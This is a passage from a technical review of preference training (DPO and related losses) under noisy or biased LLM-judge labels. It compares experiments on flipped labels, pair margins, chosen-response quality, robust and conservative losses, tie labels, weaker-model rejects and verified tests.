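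*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines a judge's discrepancy on a pair as the judge's probability of preferring one response minus the probability in the target human population. If these discrepancies correlate with features that a reward model uses, such as length, treating the judge's labels as human labels can make the learned reward diverge from human preferences.

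The paper also shows that a developer's choice of pairs can expose a bias that was balanced out. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to cooking questions and underrates long answers to legal questions by the same amount. The errors cancel in a balanced dataset, but a developer who mostly selects cooking questions would teach the model to write long answers. Selecting close pairs could have a similar effect, because a fixed bonus for length changes more verdicts when the responses are otherwise nearly equal.

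*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) created such a bias on purpose. Besides flipping labels at random, the researchers flipped some according to response length, so that shorter responses appeared better. They then measured how accurately the trained models ranked test pairs, which can show damage to a model's preferences but not how much shorter its own responses become.

### Experiments with flipped labels

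Most experiments on label noise randomly flip a known share of the labels and compare the resulting models. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) did this on Plasma Plan, a planning dataset. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compared DPO-trained models with their starting models. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured accuracy on preference pairs, apparently for ordinary DPO.

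| Study | Measure | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* | Win rate against PaLM 2-L | – | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% | – |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* | Win rate against the starting model, averaged over four settings | 76.7% | – | 69.7% | – | 59.7% |
| *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* | Accuracy on preference pairs | 63.6% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

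On Plasma Plan, the model won only 47.7% of comparisons before preference training, so it kept most of its gain even with 30% of labels flipped. In the second row, the advantage over 50% fell from 26.7 points to 19.7 with 20% of labels flipped and to 9.7 with 40% flipped. The models kept 74% and 36% of their advantage, though the flips left only 60% and 20% of the signal. Win rates need not rise in proportion to the signal, and with enough pairs a weakened signal can still give training a fairly reliable direction.

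The damage also depends on the data. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and describes ordinary DPO as highly sensitive to the flipped labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports that DPO performed worse with high noise on film-review and dialogue data, and proposes a corrected loss of the kind discussed in the next section.

Adding noise to the labels often does less harm when the noise rate is low than when it is already high. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points when the rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This is consistent with the rapid growth in the number of pairs needed as noise increases. At 45% noise, the trained models still won more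 than half their comparisons.

With completely random labels, the win rate fell below half, so training made the models worse. Such labels give an average signal of zero, so random variation moves the model away from its starting point in no useful direction. The same paper found that three types of noise did similar harm when applied at the same rate. That finding does not justify the same conclusion about a consistent preference for length, because such a preference does not average out.

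The datasets in such experiments contain mistakes before anyone flips a label. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, and 20% of those in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, because a model disagreed with them. On both datasets, DPO then improved the starting model more than it had with the original labels, so the reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced. The paper notes that wrong labels were mixed in with hard-to-label pairs.

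If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random raises the noise rate to 45%. The original errors halve the signal (the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones), and the flips then reduce the remainder to a fifth. A study can therefore still estimate the effect of its own flips, but its "0%" condition may already be quite noisy.

Random flips affect clear and close pairs equally often, while a judge errs more often on close pairs. At the same overall noise rate, a judge that erred mainly on near-ties would probably do less harm than these experiments suggest, though this does not apply to subtle errors.

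### Training on small and large gaps

Other experiments vary the gap between the responses rather than the labels. For each prompt, Xiao and colleagues selected the responses with the highest and lowest scores and five others, with scores at the average and at one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven responses form 21 kinds of pair. The team trained four models on each kind, or 84 in all, using labels from a reward model. Models trained on pairs with small score gaps did poorly, but no trained model did worse than its starting model.

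A follow-up with 400 responses per prompt always used the highest-scored response as the chosen one, which isolates the effect of the rejected response. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval.

| Rejected response | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above average | 28.4% |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
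| One standard deviation below average | 48.3% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| Lowest-scored | 42.0% |

The closest pairs produced a gain of less than five points, compared with about 25 for most of the pairs with wider gaps. This may be partly because the reward model often ranked the closest pairs wrongly. But the responses may also have been so alike that the model could learn little even from correct labels. In the main experiment, the training loss for this kind of pair barely fell, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model could not distinguish the two responses. They did not check the reward model's accuracy at each gap, so either explanation fits the results.

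*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) found that leaving out most of the closer pairs hardly hurt training. Raising the minimum gap in rubric scores from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. But the stricter filter increased the share of chosen responses that came from a teacher model, which may have made up for the lost pairs. The study included no run without a filter, so it does not show what the closest pairs would have added.

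Learning to rank close pairs correctly may not make a model write better responses either. Chittepu and colleagues used labels marking which of two preferences is stronger, and trained the model to give the stronger one a larger margin. One version of their dataset represented every preference equally, while the other paired preferences at random, which gave the strong ones more influence.

| Training data | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
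|---|---|---|
| Every preference represented equally | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Strong preferences represented more often | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The first version was more accurate mainly because it ranked more of the weak preferences correctly, though it ranked fewer of the strong ones correctly. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences and that this hurt its writing. They didn't check how many of those preferences had wrong labels.

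Their noise tests are less informative about ordinary preference labels. They flipped only the labels saying which preference was stronger, so the better response in each pair remained the chosen one. Random flips lowered the win rates. In a second test, they made flips more likely when two preferences were similar in strength:

chance of a correct label = σ((larger gap − smaller gap) / temperature)

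Raising the temperature from 1 to 16 made the labels noisier, but accuracy rose slightly and win rates stayed between 54% and 59%. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to this noise, but the comparison has no noise-free run. At a temperature of 1, the version that favours strong preferences won 56% of comparisons, compared with 62.4% in the main experiment, so even the mildest noise may have lowered its win rate.

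### Why close pairs can still be worth labelling

Yang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about small margins. They had a labelling budget for responses to 20,000 prompts, and the trained model did best when they used it on the pairs with the smallest margins. Random pairs came second and large-margin pairs last. Over three further rounds, random selection brought moderate gains before performance fell, while small-margin selection continued to improve the model.

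But they measured the margin with the model being trained, so the responses in a small-margin pair could still differ greatly in quality. The labels also counted as correct on every pair, because PairRM, a reward model, both supplied them in place of human annotators and served as the main evaluator.

Small-margin pairs could lose their advantage with a less reliable judge. If a judge mislabelled 45% of small-margin pairs and 20% of large-margin pairs, the large-margin pairs would give a signal six times as strong. This could partly explain the conflict with Xiao and colleagues, who used one model for labels and another for evaluation. But Yang and colleagues also found that small-margin pairs worked better when GPT-4 was the evaluator, so the gain did not come only from a closer fit to PairRM's scoring.

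It is also unclear whether the small-margin labels were more useful because they gave the model more information. Most of PairRM's labels were hard to predict from the model's existing preferences, on large-margin pairs as well as small-margin ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that large-margin pairs may have led the model to overfit to preferences it already held confidently. To find out how much label reliability matters, researchers could train on the same pairs several times and change only the judge that labels them.

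Labels may also be more useful early in training. Yang and colleagues divided the same total number of prompts over three rounds in two ways. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the win rate was 13.5% when they used half of the prompts in the first round and a sixth in the last, and 12.1% when they did the reverse. The difference was much smaller with PairRM as the evaluator (19.4% versus 19.1%). They think a better early model produces better data for later rounds.

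### The quality of the chosen response

Pairs with wide quality gaps may help partly because their chosen responses tend to be better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separated the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. It used a reward model to sort responses to each prompt into five levels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on pairs from different combinations of levels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7% before this training.

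| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Pairing the best response with the next best trained a better model than pairing a good response with the worst. In a more controlled comparison, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

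These results are compatible with Xiao and colleagues' follow-up, where training on the closest pairs worked poorly. The quality of the rejected response mattered a lot when it was close to that of the chosen one, but hardly at all between average and two standard deviations below average. A pair may need some minimum gap in quality to teach the model anything, and beyond that gap the quality of the chosen response may matter more.

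The same finding helps explain why wrong labels do more harm on subtle-error pairs. A wrong label on such a pair makes the faulty response the chosen one, whereas a wrong label on two nearly tied good responses still leaves a good one chosen. Wrong labels lower the average quality of chosen responses by the expected loss calculated earlier, which was far larger for the invented subtle-error pair than for a near-tie.

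Good chosen responses can make the comparison with rejected ones almost unnecessary. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that if the chosen responses are fixed in advance and the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO does nearly the same thing as training the model to imitate the chosen responses. The rejected responses contribute little because the average of ∇ log π over a model's own responses is zero. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, the two methods reached win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%.

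Late in training, however, the chosen response usually comes from the current model too. If a judge picks at random, the chosen and rejected terms both average to zero at the start of the round, so the model learns nothing on average, no matter how good its responses are. Any consistent change has to come from the judge's choices, whether they reflect real differences in quality or a bias such as a preference for length.

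## What can trainers do with pairs their judge cannot rank?

If a judge can't reliably rank a pair, a trainer can discard the pair, reduce its influence, replace one of its responses or get a better label. The best choice depends on whether the pair is a near-tie or contains a subtle error.

### Discarding pairs

A trainer can run the judge on each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs on which it chooses the same response twice. Suppose the judge is right with probability p in each order, independently. Then:

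share of kept labels that are right = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is 0.8, this filter keeps 68% of pairs and cuts the label noise rate from 20% to 6%. If p is 0.55, it keeps about half the pairs and only cuts the noise rate from 45% to 40%. It also removes every pair on which the judge chose a response because it came first, but it catches none of the errors of a judge that always chooses the longer response.

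Many mistakes on subtle-error pairs also remain when the two responses are swapped. Based on its JudgeBench results, Skywork's judge would mislabel about 37% of pairs if it judged each pair once, with the responses in random order. Keeping only the pairs that get the same verdict in both orders would lower that to 34%.

Trainers can also discard pairs whose scores are close. This loses little when the two responses are about equally good, and in one experiment described earlier, leaving out most of the closer pairs hardly hurt training. But in RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct description and the false one had almost the same score, so nearly any threshold would remove that pair. The longer false version scored higher than both, so a pair matching it with the correct description would be more likely to pass the filter, with the false version labeled as better.

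Trainers who discard pairs with subtle errors lose useful signal if the judge is right more often than not and its mistakes are random. Discarding these pairs is better if the judge usually misses a particular kind of error.

### Correcting for a known noise rate

A trainer who keeps unreliable pairs can change the loss to allow for wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* compares two ways to do this. With m as the DPO margin, e as the noise rate and σ as the logistic function, they are:

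conservative loss = −(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

robust loss = [−(1 − e) log σ(m) + e log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

Take a pair with m = 1 and a noise rate of 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for the label as given and 1.313 for the reversed label, so:

conservative loss = 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513

robust loss = (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020

What matters for training is the slope of the loss, which sets how strongly the pair pushes the model towards the chosen response.

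| Loss (e = 0.2) | Value at m = 1 | Weight of the update at m = 1 | What happens as m grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.313 | 0.27 | The weight falls towards 0 |
| Conservative | 0.513 | 0.07 | The weight reaches 0 at m = 1.39, then turns negative |
| Robust | −0.020 | 0.60 | The weight never falls below 0.33 |

The conservative loss stops the model from becoming too sure of any label. The robust loss pushes harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, but its errors cancel on average. For example, if 20% of labels are reversed, a pair might have a robust loss of −0.020 with the correct label and 1.647 with the reversed one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is the ordinary loss with the correct label.

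The conservative loss lacks this property. With 20% of labels wrong, the margin settles at 1.39 under ordinary DPO but at only 0.75 under the conservative loss, which further weakens a preference already weakened by the noise.

*Provably Robust DPO* tested the conservative and robust losses by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with the conservative loss and 0.99 with the robust loss, which matched ordinary DPO on clean labels. The conservative loss did help in training a reward model for PPO, raising the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87, while the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

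This test favoured the robust loss because the researchers reversed labels at random and at a known rate. They had also removed every pair whose true rewards differed by 0.1 or less, so the experiment provides little evidence about near-ties. On real dialogue data, where they didn't know the noise rate, they tried four values with the robust loss, and 10% worked best. Llama-2-7B's win rate then improved by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for the conservative loss.

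Later results are less encouraging. *CompassDPO* found that both losses slowed the damage from reversed labels in a safety dataset, but performance still dropped noticeably at higher noise rates. The strongest competing method, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, weights pairs differently and has an extra parameter that may need tuning for each task. *CompassDPO*'s own method did best, by reducing the parts of an update that conflict with the model's current margins. This should help when the model is right and the label is wrong, but it could also suppress a correct label on an error the model hasn't learned to avoid.

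The robust loss also does not recover the information lost to noise. *Provably Robust DPO* calculates that training with this loss on noisy data takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as training on clean data, which matches the increase in the previous section's table.

### Why one noise rate is not enough

Both losses, as tested, use one noise rate for every pair, but a judge makes more mistakes on close pairs. In the mixed dataset from the previous section, the noise rate was 45% on close pairs and 5% on clear ones, or 37% overall. With e set to 0.37, the robust loss gets the average update right at the start of training. But the clear pairs affect that update about 3.5 times as much as they would under ordinary DPO with correct labels, and the close pairs only 0.4 times as much.

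A trainer who could estimate each pair's noise rate would do better with the conservative loss. The table shows the strength of the signal relative to random variation at the start of training, assuming that every correct label would push the model equally far in the same direction.

| Treatment of the mixed dataset | Signal relative to random variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on all pairs | 1.00 |
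| Either corrected loss with a single noise rate of 37% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary DPO on the clear pairs only | 1.55 |
| Conservative loss with a separate rate for each group | 1.59 |
| Robust loss with a separate rate for each group | 0.43 |

A single rate scales every initial update by the same factor, much like changing the learning rate. With separate rates, the conservative loss gives unreliable pairs less weight, while the robust loss gives them more weight to compensate for their wrong labels. The conservative loss is only slightly better than discarding the close pairs, which suggests that near-ties are rarely worth complicated handling.

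Neither loss corrects a consistent bias. If the judge mislabels 60% of the pairs that contain one kind of error, no noise rate below 50% will reverse those labels.

### Margins and uncertainty penalties

A trainer can also require a larger margin on pairs where one response is clearly better:

loss = −log σ(m − d)

Here d is the required margin. At the start of training, a pair has a weight of 0.50 if d is 0 and 0.88 if d is 2. A wrong label on a near-tie still pushes the model the wrong way, but it has less influence than a clear pair.

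Chittepu and colleagues compared several ways to set the required margin, d. One bases it on the difference between the two responses' scores. Their own method, introduced in the previous section, takes two preferences and uses the model's current margin on the weaker one as the required margin on the stronger one. Only the pair with the stronger preference updates the model.

| How the trainer sets the margin | Win rate against ordinary DPO | RewardBench, Chat | RewardBench, Chat Hard |
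|---|---|---|---|
| No margin (ordinary DPO) | – | 75.7% | 64.5% |
| The same for every pair | 54.9% | 76.9% | 64.1% |
| From the difference in scores | 61.3% | 80.4% | 63.3% |
| Inferred, with strong preferences more common | 62.4% | 82.7% | 62.5% |
| Inferred, with every preference equally common | 57.8% | 87.7% | 59.6% |

Methods that improved accuracy more on ordinary chat lost more on Chat Hard, which consists mostly of polished responses that ignore the request. Margins may therefore improve a model's writing while making it slightly worse at recognising mistakes in polished responses. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 preferences, the trade-off was reversed. Margins based on scores raised accuracy on Chat Hard from 62.2% to 63.9% but lowered it on Chat from 64.3% to 61.1%.

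Shen and colleagues take the margin from the frozen reference model instead. Their loss requires a larger margin if that model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response, and a smaller one if it assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. Labels that contradict the reference model's ranking therefore have less influence at first. This reduces the harm a noisy judge can do to a good model, but it also makes the model's own mistakes harder to correct.

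Houliston and colleagues used uncertainty rather than the size of the gap. They trained five reward models on different parts of a dialogue dataset and measured how much the models disagreed about each response. One of their losses adds the chosen response's uncertainty to the margin and subtracts the rejected response's. If the two uncertainties are equal, as they may well be in a near-tie, they cancel and the penalty has no effect.

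The loss that Houliston and colleagues prefer avoids this by multiplying each response's part of the margin by a factor that grows with that response's uncertainty. They say this weakens updates on uncertain pairs, but at the start of training it strengthens them, because the same factor multiplies the update. It weakens them later, when the larger margin makes the loss level off sooner.

The test used GPT-2 Medium, which has only 355 million parameters. The average reward was about 0.00 with ordinary DPO and 0.10 with the multiplied version. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain pairs, the averages were −0.27 and −0.08. The model had scored −0.25 on those prompts before preference training, so ordinary DPO did not improve it there. The same five reward models apparently provided both the penalties and the final scores, so the gain might be smaller with an independent judge.

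Disagreement among reward models also misses the errors they share, so pairs with those errors keep their full influence.

### Labelling ties as ties

A trainer can instead keep near-ties without choosing a winner. One way is to add a threshold, t, to the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that the first response wins = σ(m − t)

chance that the second response wins = σ(−m − t)

chance of a tie = the remainder

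With t = 1, two equal responses tie 46% of the time, and the chance of a tie falls to 22% at a margin of 2. Training on a tie therefore pulls a positive or negative margin back towards zero. The margin is zero at the start of a round, so a tie has no effect until other pairs shift the model.

Training on ties can be useful when the tied responses differ in length. If other labels push the model towards longer responses, ties between long and short ones counteract that. But the method needs a judge that recognises near-ties, and GPT-4.1 rarely called a tie even when visitors to Search Arena had no preference. When one response contains a subtle error, calling the pair a tie is less harmful than choosing the wrong response, but it discourages the model from learning that the other is better.

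### Taking the rejected response from a weaker model

A trainer can create pairs with a wider gap in quality instead of ranking two similar responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a small model write each chosen response and an even smaller model write the rejected one. They labeled the pairs by model size, without a judge. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write a better response than either.

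In a pilot experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it learned to imitate the chosen responses from weaker models, but rose to 64.5 when it trained with DPO on pairs containing those same responses. This is a reason for caution about a filter that Houliston and colleagues describe, which discards a pair if the model being trained can already write a better response than the chosen one.

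The main experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The original Tulu recipe takes responses from much larger models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced the resulting pairs with responses from two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training after the imitation stage | Average of 11 benchmarks | Average without AlpacaEval |
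|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 61.7 |
| Original Tulu pairs | 63.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 66.1 |

GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead lowered the average slightly, to 62.9. The size-based labels could therefore be quite noisy without doing much harm, probably because the larger model's responses were better on average.

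Geng and colleagues also trained Tulu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the largest model (72 billion parameters) with the 32-billion or 14-billion one made Tulu worse than before preference training. They suspect Tulu learned to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own.

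*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, applies the same idea to reasoning. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate a stronger model's reasoning made it worse, but pairing that reasoning with much weaker responses produced useful training data.

The approach doesn't always work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) replaced a mixed preference dataset with pairs from two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and the new pairs performed worse than the original data. The average changes in benchmark scores included a gain of 1.6% and a loss of 3.0%.

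There is also a theoretical reason to expect less benefit late in training. For a simple classifier, Geng and colleagues prove that the useful part of the signal is proportional to:

(a_chosen − a_rejected) × (1 − a_student²)

Here a measures how closely a model's parameters align with the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. If the first bracket is 0.1, the signal is 0.075 for a student that is right 67% of the time (a = 0.5) and 0.010 for one that is right 90% of the time (a = 0.95). The signal also has to outweigh a second term, which grows when the difference between the two teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. Language models are far more complicated, so this is only a hint about how they behave.

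### The risk of learning style

Two models can differ in style as well as quality, which is why JudgeBench takes both responses in a pair from one model. In a test by Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it learned to add headings without limit and averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading.

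Any consistent difference in length or formatting between a large and a small model could have a similar effect. Part of the Tulu gain may come from style, since more than a third of it was on AlpacaEval, which relies on an AI judge. But the average of the other ten benchmarks also rose 4.4 points, and the mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 42.6, so the model learned more than how to write attractive responses.

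Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, studied what models learn from rejected responses when every label is verified. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. GPT-4o wrote every chosen solution, and only the source of the rejected solutions varied. Each chosen solution had to pass a set of tests, and each rejected one had to fail at least one test.

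Training with rejected solutions from smaller models always produced a better model than training with the student's own failures. For the 14-billion-parameter student, taking the rejected solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama instead of a model of the student's size raised the share of correct programs from 59.7% to 63.3%. Wrong labels can't explain the difference. Cai and colleagues suggest that many of the student's own failures are near misses, too similar to correct solutions for DPO to learn much from the contrast.

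They tested this explanation by choosing among several failures from the same model. For each prompt, the alternatives passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With failures from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the student reached 63.1% when they chose the ones it was less likely to write and 61.9% when they chose the ones it was more likely to write.

But some of the benefit didn't depend on the particular mistake. Rejected programs still worked better than gibberish after Cai and colleagues moved them to unrelated prompts and shuffled their words and symbols. Weak rejected responses may improve a model's programming overall without teaching it to avoid the subtle errors it still makes, so a higher overall pass rate doesn't show whether those errors became less common.

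### Sending pairs to people

People can provide better labels, but their labels help much more on some close pairs than on others. Based on the earlier calculation, a perfect label would prevent almost 40 times as much expected quality loss on the hypothetical subtle-error pair as on a near-tie with a gap of 0.1.

Human labels on near-ties aren't perfect either. Collecting more votes per pair adds little accuracy when each rater is only slightly better than chance, and it can't settle differences in taste.

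The difficulty is finding the pairs on which people would help. Disagreement between judges is one guide, since Kohli's panel differed from the human majority far more often when its votes were split. But a trainer who sends people only the pairs that split the judges will spend some of the budget on near-ties and overlook subtle errors that every judge misses. A model's disagreement with existing labels has a similar weakness, since *RLTHF* found wrong labels mixed in with pairs that were hard to label. Trainers could also send experts a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts to find out which errors it regularly misses.

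Experts may help more by writing reference answers than by choosing between responses. Human references greatly improved judges' verdicts on questions the judges had answered incorrectly. A reference can also be reused when the model being trained writes new responses to the same question, whereas a preference label covers only one pair.

### Replacing the judge with a check

In mathematics and code, answer keys and tests can label pairs in which one response has a subtle error, however convincing that response looks. Cai and colleagues labelled 24,248 pairs of programs this way and used them for DPO. A trainer can also use the test or answer-key result directly as a reward.

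These checks have gaps, but incomplete tests do less harm than a judge that prefers faulty programs. If every test is sound, any program that fails one is faulty, so the label can't rank a faulty program above a correct one. It may still rank a program with an undetected fault above one whose fault the tests caught. Answer keys have the weaknesses already described for JudgeBench.

Checks can't rank two responses that both pass. If they differ only in style, the trainer has to treat the pair as a tie or go back to judging preferences, as with most advice and conversation.

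| Remedy | Best suited to | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep verdicts that survive an order swap | Near-ties | Two runs of the judge | Keeps stable mistakes |
| Discard pairs with close scores | Near-ties | Scores that reflect real gaps | Loses subtle-error pairs |
| Conservative loss | Near-ties | A noise rate for each group of pairs | Weakens correct labels too |
| Robust loss | Both, if errors are random | An accurate noise rate and many pairs | Can't correct a consistent bias |
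| Per-pair margins or uncertainty penalties | Near-ties | A measure of the gap or of uncertainty | Misses confident mistakes |
| Tie labels | Near-ties | A judge that recognises ties | Can hide a real error |
| Rejected response from a weaker model | Near-ties, by replacing them | Two models of different ability | May teach style instead of the remaining errors |
| Labels or references from experts | Subtle-error pairs | Relevant knowledge and a way to find the pairs | Expensive, with little benefit on near-ties |
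| Tests and answer keys | Subtle-error pairs | Answers that a program can check | Can't rank two correct responses |
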